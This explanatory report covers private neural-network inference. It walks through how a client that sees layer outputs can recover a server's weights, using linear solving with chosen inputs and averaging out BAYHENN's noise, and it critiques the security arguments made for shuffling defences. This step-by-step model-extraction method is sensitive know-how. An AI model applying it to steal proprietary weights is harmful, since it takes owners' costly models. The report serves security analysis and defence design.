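# Recovering a neural network's weights from its exposed layer outputs, and whether shuffling the values prevents it

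## What the client sees in a split network, and what it means to recover weights

Private inference lets a client use a server's neural network when neither is willing to show the other its data. The client supplies an input, such as a medical scan or a line of text. The server owns the network's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Cryptography can hide both the input and the weights throughout the computation, but it is slow. Some systems run faster by giving the client each layer's output. These outputs contain information about the weights, so designers have added noise to them or shuffled their values into a secret random order. Other researchers have tried to recover the weights despite these defenses.

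### A network with two hidden neurons

A neural network alternates linear layers with nonlinear steps. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the bias: y = Wx + b. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, A and B:

- A = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1
- B = x₁ + x₂ − 4

The weight matrix W has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), with one row per neuron and one column per input. With biases of 1 and −4, the layer turns the input (3, 2) into A = 5 and B = 1. Next comes a nonlinear step, most commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone, so here it changes nothing. (For the input (1, 2), the layer would give 1 and −1, and ReLU would turn the −1 into 0.) A second linear layer then computes 3A + 5B + 2 and returns 22.

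The pair (5, 1) is a layer output. Anyone who knows that (3, 2) went in and that 5 came out of neuron A has one equation in that neuron's two weights and its bias. A few more inputs, with their outputs, give enough equations to solve for all three. Exposing layer outputs therefore endangers the weights. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, the client can extract the weights by solving a linear system.

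Large networks are also built from linear layers and nonlinear steps. The convolutions in an image classifier are linear layers whose matrices are mostly zeros and repeat the same few weights. Transformers, the networks behind language models, use other nonlinear steps besides ReLU, including GELU, softmax and layer normalization. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, and layer normalization adjusts a list to have a standard average and spread.

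### Why a service splits the work

The design has to provide both input privacy, which means the server does not learn the client's data, and model confidentiality, which means the client does not learn the server's weights. Those weights are often costly to produce, and a competitor could reuse them. Under the standard in the slides for Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' *MUSE* (2021), a private-inference system, each side should learn at most the prediction. Model confidentiality here covers the values of the weights but not the architecture, which both parties have to know to run the protocol. It also doesn't cover what a client can infer from final answers alone, since every prediction service reveals those.

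Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the client encrypts a number μ with a secret key s, which is a list of numbers. The client draws a random list a and a small random error e, then sends the server a and b = s·a + μ + e, where the arithmetic wraps around at 1. Only the holder of s can subtract s·a from b, which leaves μ plus the error. Because μ must be one of p evenly spaced values, rounding to the nearest one removes the error if it is smaller than half the spacing.

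Adding two such ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers, and multiplying one by a whole-number weight multiplies the hidden number by that weight. A linear layer needs only these two operations. The server knows its own weights, so it never has to multiply one ciphertext by another, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as especially computationally demanding. But the errors grow with every operation, and ReLU is neither a sum nor a product. A server that does everything under encryption usually has to approximate ReLU with polynomials and occasionally run a slow procedure called bootstrapping to reduce the error.

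Secret sharing hides a number by splitting it between parties. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 256. To share the number 5, one party takes a random number, say 200, and the other takes 61; the sum, 261, wraps around to 5. Each share alone looks random. The parties can add two shared numbers by adding their own shares separately, but to multiply them, they must exchange messages. Weights and layer outputs are fractions, so systems first scale them up by a power of two and round them to whole numbers.

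Hybrid systems use encryption for the linear layers and shares for the rest. In Chen and Fan's *SEEK* (2022), which describes an attack on such systems, the server computes an encrypted layer output y, subtracts a random number r that it keeps, and sends the result. The client decrypts this to get y − r, which looks random. The server and client then hold shares of y and run a joint protocol to apply ReLU. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) reports that these joint protocols take up most of the running time. Systems that show the client its layer outputs do so to avoid these protocols.

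### Three ways to divide a network

In client-aided inference, the server leaves out the random number r. The client decrypts y, applies the nonlinear step, encrypts the result and returns it for the next linear layer. A network with twenty linear layers needs about twenty such exchanges, and each adds little overhead. With the small network above, the client would see 5 and 1, and then the answer 22. If the server shuffled the values first, the client would see the same two numbers without knowing which neuron produced which. ReLU works equally well in either order.

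A second arrangement is also called split inference. The client's device runs the first few layers and sends their output to a cloud, which runs the rest. *DRAG* (2025) traces the idea to 2017 work by Kang and colleagues on saving time and power on small devices. Here the cloud is the attacker, and it tries to recover the client's input. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) tested shuffling in this setting on vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. Shuffling the order of the patches reduced a standard image-reconstruction attack's similarity score from 0.700 to 0.246, where 1 is a perfect match. But the lists still carried traces of each patch's original position, and a second network trained to read those traces put most patches back in place. This result does not directly apply to client-aided systems, which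 shuffle the values within a list rather than the order of whole lists.

The third arrangement puts the whole model on the client's device. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains that a phone's owner can extract a stored model from an app by reverse engineering or by copying the device's memory. Some designs therefore use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the device's owner cannot read. This protected area is too slow to run a large model alone. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear operations make up under 8% of the computation, so designers keep those inside the protected area and send the heavy matrix work to an ordinary graphics chip. They disguise the weights before sending them, for instance by putting the columns in a secret order. The graphics chip does the multiplication,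 and the protected area restores the original column order in the product.

| Arrangement | Curious party | What it sees | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client computes the nonlinear steps | The client | Every layer output, whether plain, noisy or shuffled | The server's weights |
| Client's device runs the early layers | The cloud | The layer output at the point where the network divides | The client's input |
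| Client's device runs disguised weights beside a protected chip | The client, as owner of the device | The disguised weights, the inputs released to the graphics chip, and their products | The server's weights |

The device owner in the third arrangement can usually also consult a public model related to the secret one. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, which the attacker can download and compare with the disguised weights. This report mainly covers the first arrangement, client-aided inference, where attacks start from the layer outputs instead.

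### What the client may do

Cryptographers usually distinguish semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see, from malicious parties, which may depart from it in any way (Aumann and Lindell, 2007, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*). A semi-honest client can still do harm because it chooses its own inputs, may send the same one thousands of times, and keeps everything it receives.

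Much of the work on private inference assumes semi-honest parties. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *SIMC* that many efficient two-party systems relied on this assumption before Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that a malicious client could extract the server's whole model. Secret sharing makes cheating easy. In the example above, a client that holds the share 61 can report 64 instead, which changes the hidden number to 8 without the server noticing.

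In client-aided inference, it is harder to draw the line between following the protocol and breaking it. The protocol tells the client to return the result of the nonlinear step, but the server receives that result encrypted and has no simple way to check it. Li and colleagues count tampering with these values as a breach of the semi-honest model, and they designed their attack to work without it. Biswas and colleagues let the client send any values in every round. A defence that holds only against clients who don't tamper gives a weaker guarantee, and an attack that works without tampering is more worrying for a server.

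### Four grades of extraction

"Stealing a model" can mean several things. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out four goals, from the strictest to the loosest:

- Exact extraction: the copy has the same architecture and every weight has the same value in the same place.
- Functionally equivalent extraction: the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, though its weights may differ.
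- Fidelity extraction: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues count agreement on the predicted label.
- Task accuracy extraction: the copy does the job as well as the original, judged against the right answers.

Fidelity and accuracy require different answers wherever the original network is wrong. If it labels a certain wolf as a dog, a high-fidelity copy should make the same mistake, while a copy built for accuracy should not. An attacker can pursue either goal by training a new network on the original's answers, but such copies tend not to match the original completely. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had the complete training data and settings.

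Recovering a functionally equivalent network can be infeasible for an attacker who sees only final outputs. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks, two layers deep and 3k neurons wide for a chosen k, that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Finding that fraction takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values an input can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so k = 10 means about 10²⁴ queries. These networks are worst cases, and the bound assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. They point out that functionally equivalent extraction becomes practical when that assumption fails. In client-aided inference it fails by design, because the client also sees the outputs of intermediate layers.

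### Why the order of the neurons does not matter

Exact extraction fails for a different reason. Many sets of weights compute the same function. If we list neuron B before neuron A in the small network, the rows of the first weight matrix change places, and so do the two biases. For the input (3, 2), the layer output becomes (1, 5) instead of (5, 1). If the second layer's weights also change places, from (3, 5) to (5, 3), the network still computes 5·1 + 3·5 + 2 = 22. The output also stays the same for every other input, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. Moving the neurons without their outgoing weights changes the output to 3·1 + 5·5 + 2 = 30.

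Let P be a matrix that reorders a list, and let σ be the nonlinear step. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ does not change the output of the network W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. ReLU and GELU apply the same function to every entry, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and P⁻¹ then cancels P. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

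In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's answers unchanged. A client that sees the layer outputs can rule out this rescaling, because neuron A would then output 10 instead of 5. This holds even if the outputs are shuffled, since shuffling hides only their order.

An attacker who recovers every layer's weights in some unknown order can therefore still have a working copy, as long as the order of each layer's outputs matches the order of the next layer's inputs. Li and colleagues show that this holds through successive Transformer layers, since softmax and layer normalization also return their results in the order the values arrived. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, the copy is functionally equivalent but not exact, and the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to run the model.

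Much more information is lost when the order is lost separately in each column of a matrix. In the small network, the first column of W holds 2 and 1, the weights on x₁. Swapping them while leaving the second column unchanged turns neuron A into x₁ − x₂ + 1 and neuron B into 2x₁ + x₂ − 4. The matrix still contains all its original values, but the input (3, 2) now gives 28 instead of 22, and no reordering of the neurons restores the original output.

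## Unprotected and noisy layer outputs: client-aided encryption and BAYHENN

Some client-aided systems show the client every layer output with its values in their original order. *GELU-Net* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which several clients train a shared network on a server. (The name stands for "globally encrypted, locally unencrypted" and is unrelated to the GELU function.) Each client encrypts its data with the Paillier scheme. Paillier can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, which is enough for a linear layer, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers together. The server sends each layer's result to the client for the nonlinear step.

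Exchanging values with the client takes less time than approximating the nonlinear step under encryption. Zhang and colleagues timed one nonlinear step at 8.9 milliseconds, including 5 for communication. CryptoNets, an earlier system that keeps everything encrypted, replaces the nonlinear step with squaring, which took 90.6 milliseconds. A closer polynomial approximation took 1,619.6 milliseconds. On LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, GELU-Net took 85.5 seconds per inference and CryptoNets took 3,009.6. GELU-Net was also more accurate, at 98.9% against 96.7%, because the client computes the real nonlinear function instead of an approximation.

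Biswas and colleagues put two later systems in the same family: nGraph-HE2 (2019) and the hybrid mode of Zama's Concrete-ML software library. In both, the client sees the exact values that go into each nonlinear step. Biswas and colleagues list the threat from a dishonest client as "not addressed" in this family.

### Solving for the weights

Take a linear layer with two inputs and two neurons:

W = [[2, −1], [0, 3]], b = (1, 4)

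The client doesn't know the six numbers in W and b. It first sends the input (0, 0). The weights contribute nothing, so the layer returns the bias, (1, 4). Next it sends (1, 0) and gets (3, 4). Subtracting the bias leaves (2, 0), the first column of W. Finally it sends (0, 1) and gets (0, 7), and subtracting the bias leaves (−1, 3), the second column. These three requests give the client all six numbers exactly. Biswas and colleagues describe the same procedure for layers of any size, including convolutions, which they write as matrices.

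The inputs don't have to be zeros and ones. A neuron with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 unknowns. Every input-output pair gives one equation for that neuron, and it gives one for each of the other neurons in the layer at the same time. The number of pairs required is therefore d + 1, however many neurons the layer has. In matrix form, let each column of X hold one input with a 1 written underneath it for the bias, and let the columns of Y hold the matching outputs. Then

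Y = [W b] X, and so [W b] = Y X⁻¹

as long as X has d + 1 linearly independent columns, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. With more pairs than that, the client can look for the weights that fit all of them best.

Deeper layers are no better protected. The client computes the nonlinear step itself, so it knows both the input and the output of the next linear layer. Each inference therefore gives it one input-output pair for every linear layer, and it can use the same batch of inferences to recover the weights of all of them. If the widest layer takes 512 inputs, the client needs about 513 inferences, however many layers the network has. A semi-honest client can do this too, since it may choose any input to the first layer and can use whatever values the network produces in later layers. A malicious client can do it more easily because it can send zeros and ones directly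 to every layer.

### What limits the accuracy

The inputs to a deeper layer may not be independent. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input the client has tried, the equations don't constrain the weights leading out of that neuron. Layer normalization causes a more systematic gap because it shifts a list of values so that they average zero. Any later scaling can be treated as part of the next layer's weights. Adding the same constant to every weight in a row of the next matrix then changes nothing, because the constant multiplies a sum that is always zero. No number of queries will reveal that constant, but the client doesn't need it, since any choice gives a functionally equivalent copy. With the ReLU neuron, however, a new input might activate it and expose a mistake in the copy.

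Rounding also affects how exactly the client can recover the weights. Encrypted systems work with whole numbers, and if a layer's weights are whole numbers and the client sees its exact output, the solution is exact too. Biswas and colleagues tested Concrete-ML with weights and layer outputs rounded to 6 bits, which allows only 64 values. A client with a close estimate of such a weight can round it to the nearest permitted value. Systems that carry fractions and drop the last digits leave a small error in every equation.

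The effect of that error on the recovered weights depends on the inputs. Suppose the client already knows the bias of the first neuron above and needs only the weights, 2 and −1. It sends (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). After subtracting the bias, it gets outputs of 1 and 0.99, and solving the two equations gives the right weights. If the system rounds outputs to one decimal place, both become 1.0, and the solution changes to 1 and 0. The inputs are so similar that the solution depends on a difference of 0.01 between the outputs, which rounding removes. The condition number measures this sensitivity by bounding how much a relative error in the outputs can grow in the solution. It is about 400 for this pair of inputs and 1, the best possible value, for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

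If a client feeds ordinary photographs or sentences into a network, the inputs to the deeper layers will tend to be similar and badly conditioned, and the client will need more than the minimum number of pairs. This numerical problem isn't a defence, because the server has no control over it and the client can always collect more data.

### How much harder it is with final answers alone

Recovering weights from final answers alone is a separate line of research, and it shows how much the client gains by seeing inside the network. A ReLU network's answer changes linearly with the input until a neuron switches on or off, where it bends. In the two-neuron network from the introduction, neuron B computes x₁ + x₂ − 4, so the answer bends wherever x₁ + x₂ = 4. An attacker who locates those bends learns the ratio of B's weights and bias, 1 : 1 : −4, but not their scale. The attacker has to find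 a bend for each neuron, work out which layer it belongs to, and recover the first layer before starting on the second.

In 2020 cryptanalysts used this approach on networks of 4,000 to 100,000 parameters and needed about 2¹⁸·⁵ to 2²¹·⁵ queries (roughly 370,000 to 3 million), each a whole inference. A client who could see the hidden layer's outputs would need only 785 inferences for a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, which has about 100,000 parameters. A 2024 attack on production language models recovered only the final layer.

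Attacks on small ReLU networks have improved since the 2020 result. By 2025, cryptanalysts could also extract parameters when the service returned only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", without scores. They extracted nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and the number of queries they needed grew only polynomially with the size of the network. In October 2025, however, researchers found that extracting certain neurons directly can take exponential effort. They also reduced the number of queries by using interactions between neurons in successive layers.

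Most of the early attacks dealt only with ReLU and looked for its sharp bend, which smooth nonlinear steps such as GELU don't have. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended extraction to GELU, SiLU, SELU, sigmoid and other functions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, recovering both weights and biases. So a server that returns only final answers is less safe than it was in 2020. It is still far safer than one that exposes its layer outputs, where the choice of nonlinear step makes no difference to the attack.

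### GELU-Net's limit on queries

Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem in their own system and calculated how many training iterations a client would need to recover a layer's weights. Their example is a layer with m neurons and m inputs, which has m² weights and m biases. Each iteration gives the client m equations. The weights change between iterations, but the client knows the direction of the change because it computed the gradients itself. The only new unknown is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. There are therefore m² + m + 1 unknowns, and m + 2 iterations give enough equations to solve for them. They were concerned that the weights would in turn leak training data, which in this system comes from many clients.

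Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to limit how many iterations in a row a client can train. The server picks a random number below m + 2, lets one client train for that many iterations, and then moves on to the next. It may return to the first client later. They argue that a client stopped this early has fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many weight matrices fit what it has seen, and it cannot reconstruct the real one.

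Having infinitely many candidates is a weak guarantee. In the worked example, a client stopped after the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) knows the bias and the first column exactly, even though infinitely many matrices remain possible because the second column could be anything. In a layer with 300 inputs, each neuron has 301 unknowns, so 290 independent pairs leave only 11 degrees of freedom per neuron. Each further independent pair removes one.

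The cap also depends on the weights changing. During training, other clients alter the weights between a client's visits, so the equations from two visits describe slightly different networks. Once training ends and the server only answers queries, the weights stay fixed, and equations collected months apart can be combined. The cap would then have to apply to all the queries a client ever makes. For the 300-input layer, it would cut off a paying customer before the 301st inference, and two customers could still pass the threshold by combining their records.

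The count is wrong for convolutions. The first layer of LeNet-5 slides 5 × 5 filters over the image, and each filter has 25 weights and a bias. On a 28 × 28 image without padding, a filter produces 576 outputs, all from the same 26 numbers. One suitably varied image therefore gives more than enough equations to solve for those numbers, even if the client is limited to a single inference.

Li and colleagues list query limits among the early defences that later work proved insufficient. BAYHENN's designers had already objected to such limits on practical grounds, because GELU-Net could protect its weights only by restricting how often each client used it.

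### BAYHENN's random weights

In *BAYHENN*, Xie, Wu and Sun (2019) tried to protect the weights without any such restriction by giving the client slightly wrong layer outputs. They point out that adding noise to the weights of an ordinary network badly damages its accuracy, so they used a Bayesian neural network, which learns to work with uncertain weights. It stores each weight as a bell curve, described by a mean and a variance, instead of as a single number.

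At the start of an inference, the server draws several complete sets of weights from these curves (four in the handwritten-digit test). The client sends its encrypted input, and the server runs the first linear layer once with each set. The client gets back four versions of the layer output, applies the nonlinear step to each, encrypts them and returns them for the next layer. After the last layer, the client averages the four results to get the prediction. The server can process the four networks in parallel, so the delay is not four times as long.

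Xie and colleagues compared BAYHENN with three earlier systems on the digit task. One of them, GAZELLE, never reveals a layer output to the client. It computes the nonlinear steps with garbled circuits, a cryptographic method in which one party evaluates a scrambled version of a function without learning the values inside.

| System | What the client sees | Accuracy | Time per image | Data exchanged |
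|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets | The final answer | 96.09% | 3,593 s | 595.5 MB |
| GELU-Net | Every layer output | 99.05% | 107 s | 0.83 MB |
| GAZELLE | Scrambled values and the final answer | 99.05% | 6.29 s | 77.95 MB |
| BAYHENN | Four noisy versions of every layer output | 98.93% | 1.36 s | 0.81 MB |

On a second task, spotting breast cancer in image patches, BAYHENN took 4.17 seconds and GAZELLE 21.64, with nearly the same accuracy again (83.36% against 83.58%). Data transfer took more than 90% of GAZELLE's time, mostly because of the garbled circuits. BAYHENN is thus faster than GAZELLE because it lets the client see the layer outputs. Its speed advantage over GELU-Net comes from a more modern encryption scheme that packs many numbers into one ciphertext. The noise is there only to make the exposure safe and does not add speed.

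### Why the appeal to learning with errors fails

Xie and colleagues justified the noise by pointing to a problem in cryptography called learning with errors. Someone holds a secret list of numbers s. An attacker receives many random lists a, each with the value of s·a plus a small random error, and must find s. All the arithmetic wraps around at some fixed number. This would be a routine linear system without the errors, but with them the best known methods take impractically long once the lists are long enough. Regev proved that the problem is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard but have not shown to be NP-hard. Xie and colleagues cite this proof when they write that solving noisy linear equations is provably NP-hard, but it does not establish that.

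In a layer of BAYHENN, the weights correspond to the secret s in learning with errors, the client's inputs to the lists a, and the random draws to the errors. But the client, who is looking for the secret, also chooses the lists. Homomorphic encryption itself rests on learning with errors and meets its conditions, because the client keeps s and draws a at random, and the server, which would like to find s, has no say in a.

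That alone can make the problem easy. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe a closely related problem in which the secret and all the other numbers are bits, and each answer is wrong with some small probability p. To find the third bit of the secret, the attacker asks about some list a, then asks again with only the third entry changed. If both answers are correct, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2p, they differ exactly when the third bit is 1. The attacker repeats this a few times and takes a majority vote to determine the bit. Recovering all n bits takes only slightly more than n queries, even though the arithmetic wraps around.

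BAYHENN doesn't have the wrap-around either. In the encryption scheme, wrapping makes s·a plus the error look uniformly random, so a guess at s that is off by 1 in a single entry fits the data no better than a random guess. Layer outputs must not wrap, or the prediction would be wrong. They stay close to the correct values, so averaging reduces the noise. Even with random inputs, the client could fit the weights by ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points.

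The arithmetic for a single neuron is short. Let its weights have means μⱼ and variances σⱼ², and let its bias have mean c and variance τ², all independent. For a fixed input x, its output has

mean μ·x + c, and variance Σⱼ xⱼ²σⱼ² + τ²

The mean is the output of an ordinary linear layer, and averaging n independent outputs divides the spread around it by √n. Suppose the first neuron of the worked example now has mean weights 2 and −1 and a mean bias of 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the input (1, 0), the client might see 3.11, 2.87, 3.05 and 2.93 in one inference, which average 2.99, while the true mean is 3. The typical error of the average is about 0.07 after one inference and 0.007 after a hundred. The client can then subtract and solve as before. It can also estimate the variances from how widely the outputs scatter.

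The averaging relies on the server drawing new networks for each inference. If the server drew its four networks once and kept them, the client would be querying four ordinary networks without noise and could solve for each one exactly.

The client does not need the exact weights to match the server's predictions. A Bayesian network has no single exact set of weights, and the server makes its predictions from random draws. A client that has the means and variances to good precision can do the same and get predictions of the same quality. Xie and colleagues had argued that the client would find it hard to solve for the exact weights. This is true of an average, which is always slightly off, but it does not stop the client from copying the network in this way.

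### What Wong and colleagues recovered

Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Model with Error*, refuted BAYHENN's security claim a year after it appeared, using theoretical analysis and experiments. They first defined security formally, which the original argument had not done. Their definition uses a security game, a standard tool in cryptography. One player holds the secret model, and an adversary tries to recover it from the answers to specified kinds of questions, called oracle queries. A system is secure if no realistic adversary can recover the model. The game represents two threat models, a semi-honest client and a malicious client, by allowing different oracle queries in each.

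Their semi-honest attack recovers all the parameters of a one-layer BAYHENN network. For a deeper network, they recover a whole model that is "as good as" the Bayesian approximation of the original, but this takes either a malicious client or more oracle queries.

The extra requirement fits the way the protocol works. A client chooses the input to the first layer and can repeat it as often as it likes. The input to the second layer depends on the random draws in the first, so it varies slightly even when the client starts from the same image. A malicious client can ignore those values and repeatedly send the second layer the same chosen list. A semi-honest client has to pass on what it computed, but it still knows each of those inputs and can fit the weights statistically, although it needs more queries to do so.

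Xie and colleagues had assumed a semi-honest client and promised protection without a limit on requests. The one-layer attack works under that assumption about the client, and the multi-layer attack uses repeated queries, which BAYHENN was meant to allow. Wong and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of learning with errors do not extend to hiding a model behind Bayesian noise.

A server could add more noise, but this gives little protection for the accuracy it loses. Doubling the noise's standard deviation means that an attacking client needs four times as many queries for the same precision. The attacker has to make those queries only once, while every increase in noise worsens the predictions for all honest users. Biswas and colleagues, who shuffle their layer outputs, mention added noise only as an option and expect it to reduce accuracy.

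## The case for shuffling, and the systems that rely on it

Shuffling hides only which neuron produced each value and leaves the values exact, whereas adding noise changes every value slightly and makes the predictions less accurate. The client can still compute the nonlinear step on the shuffled values, and the server, which has the secret order, can put the results back in place.

### Why shuffling costs so little

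Suppose a layer outputs (5, −2, 1) and the server sends the values in the order (1, 5, −2). The client applies ReLU and returns (1, 5, 0). The server reverses the shuffle and gets (5, 0, 1), which is what ReLU gives in the original order. This works because ReLU treats each value separately, which is also why the order of the neurons doesn't affect a network's answers. In mathematical terms, ReLU commutes with shuffling, as do GELU, sigmoid and tanh.

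Softmax and layer normalization use several values at once. A Transformer's layer output is a table with one row per token (a word or part of a word). Layer normalization subtracts the row's average from each value and divides by the row's standard deviation. The row (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2.16, so it becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Shuffling the row changes neither the average nor the standard deviation, so it gives the same results in the shuffled order. Yuan, Zhang and Li prove this in *Secure Transformer Inference*. Layer normalization also multiplies each column by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. These scales and shifts must be shuffled the same way or applied after the server has restored the order. Softmax divides by a sum over the row, which doesn't depend on the order either.

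Softmax and layer normalization use the sum or average of each row, which would change if a value moved to another row. Shuffling for these operations therefore has to keep each value with its row, although whole rows may change places. For a table with two rows of three values, this reduces the number of possible orders from 720 to 72 (6 orders within the first row × 6 within the second × 2 orders of the rows).

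Shuffling a list takes about one operation per value and doesn't require approximating the network's nonlinear steps. It also replaces the slow joint protocols that hybrid systems use for those steps.

### Zheng and colleagues' three servers

Later systems took much of their security argument from *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Its method is meant to let organizations train a network together without showing each other their data. Two hospitals, for example, would split their patients' records into secret shares and give one share to each of two servers, which compute the linear layers on the shares.

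For a nonlinear step, the two servers draw the same random order from a generator that both run. They put their shares in that order and send them to a third server, which adds the shares together to get the real values in shuffled order. The third server applies the nonlinear step, splits the results into new shares and sends them back. The first two servers then restore the original order.

Here, a helper that neither supplies the input nor owns the weights sees the shuffled values. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a privacy company or a government could run the helper. The helper also sees a whole batch at once. With 128 images and 500 neurons, the shuffle mixes 64,000 values, so the helper can't tell which values belong to which image.

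With 64-bit numbers, their method needs three rounds of messages and 192 bits of traffic for each ReLU. The cryptographic protocols in their comparison need at least four rounds and 1,088 bits. On a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, their method took 1.26 seconds for a batch of 128. ABY3 and SecureNN, two systems that keep the values hidden throughout, took 3.65 and 9.88 seconds. The trained networks were as accurate as ones trained normally.

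Zheng and colleagues recognized that the values can be sensitive even when shuffled. If the last layer gives one number per patient, such as a probability of disease, a shuffled batch still shows how many patients are at high risk. They therefore flip the sign of each value in that layer with probability one half before sending it. The two servers can correct the result afterwards, because sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x).

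### How much the number of orders proves

A list of n different values has n! possible orders, which is about 2.43 × 10¹⁸ for 20 values. For a layer output of 4,096 values, a common width in large language models, *PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰. No attacker could try that many orders, and the chance of guessing the right one is negligible.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only rules out attacks that require guessing the order. Suppose someone shuffles the digits of a ten-digit phone number. An attacker with a directory of 500 numbers can sort the digits of each entry and compare them with the sorted digits of the shuffled number. Usually only one entry will match. Shuffling doesn't change the sum, the largest and smallest values, or the sorted list, and an attacker may be able to use those.

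Repeated values also reduce the number of possible orders, since swapping two equal values changes nothing. Zheng and colleagues assume only that a batch contains at least a few distinct values, and real layer outputs easily meet that condition, so the number of orders is not the weak point of shuffling.

### What distance correlation measures

Zheng and colleagues also tried to measure how much a shuffled layer output reveals about the input. They used distance correlation, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. Take n inputs and write down the distance between every two of them. Do the same for the n layer outputs. If inputs that are far apart tend to have outputs that are far apart, the score is high. With A and B as the two tables of distances, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero, the estimate is

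Dcor(X, Y) = V(X, Y) / √(V(X, X) · V(Y, Y)), where V(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ AₖₗBₖₗ

A true value of 0 means the two are statistically independent. A rotated copy of the inputs would score 1, because rotation preserves all distances.

On networks that read handwritten digits, shuffling reduced the score between the images and the layer outputs from about 0.8 to about 0.03. Zheng and colleagues also tried an attack that searches a set of 3,000 leaked images for those most similar to the hidden one. Without shuffling, nearly all the images it found for a handwritten 1 were also 1s, often with the same slant and thickness. Shuffling several images together made the matches look random.

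They supported these numbers with a mathematical argument. Any list of n values can be split into its average, repeated n times, and the deviations from that average. Shuffling leaves the average unchanged and sends the deviations in a nearly random direction. If an observer can then learn almost nothing from the deviations, only the average, a single number, is left. They concluded that a shuffled layer output usually leaks less than one randomly weighted sum of the input values. Simulations with four kinds of 100-dimensional data supported this conclusion.

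The argument assumes that the shuffled deviations are nearly independent of the input, but shuffling preserves their overall size, which depends on the input. For example, when Zheng and colleagues shuffled each image's values separately, their own attack still seemed to work on one of ten images. That image was unusually dark, so its layer outputs were all small, regardless of their order.

Leaking less than one number is not necessarily safe either. A single seven-digit number is enough to tell millions of people apart. A language model holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two hidden states differ, a randomly weighted sum of each will very probably differ too. An attacker with a list of candidates may therefore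 need only that sum to find the match.

### What it can say about weights

Distance correlation is even less informative about model confidentiality. Zheng and colleagues used it to compare layer outputs with inputs because they wanted to protect the inputs. In client-aided inference, the client supplies the input and so already knows it. Model confidentiality depends on how much the inputs and shuffled outputs together reveal about the weights, which this score doesn't measure.

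The score is also an average over ordinary data, whereas a client can choose its inputs. If the client sends a layer all zeros, the layer returns its biases. Shuffling hides which neuron each bias belongs to, but the client still learns the exact value of every bias. Zheng and colleagues knew that exposed layer outputs could leak weights, since they cite the proof that this can happen in GELU-Net and BAYHENN, but they didn't test whether shuffling prevents it.

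In *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) applied distance correlation to weights. Their system, STIP, shuffles the rows and columns of a model's weight matrices before uploading them to a cloud. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the distance correlation between the original and shuffled weights averaged 0.062, compared with 0.76 when the weights were multiplied by a random matrix instead. They took the low score as evidence that the shuffled weights reveal little.

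But the shuffled model gives exactly the same answers as the original once the user has put the input and output in the matching order, and STIP depends on this. Two functionally equivalent models can therefore score close to zero, so the measure misses the kind of copying that a model's owner would worry about most. Yuan and colleagues found that the shuffled GPT-2 produces nonsense when given an ordinary prompt. This shows that a thief would also need the input and output orders, but STIP gives those to every user.

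In a later version of *STIP*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call Zheng and colleagues' result a worst-case limit on leakage. But the result is an inequality between averages over random weight matrices, and its derivation is approximate, so it doesn't rule out a much larger leak in a particular trained model.

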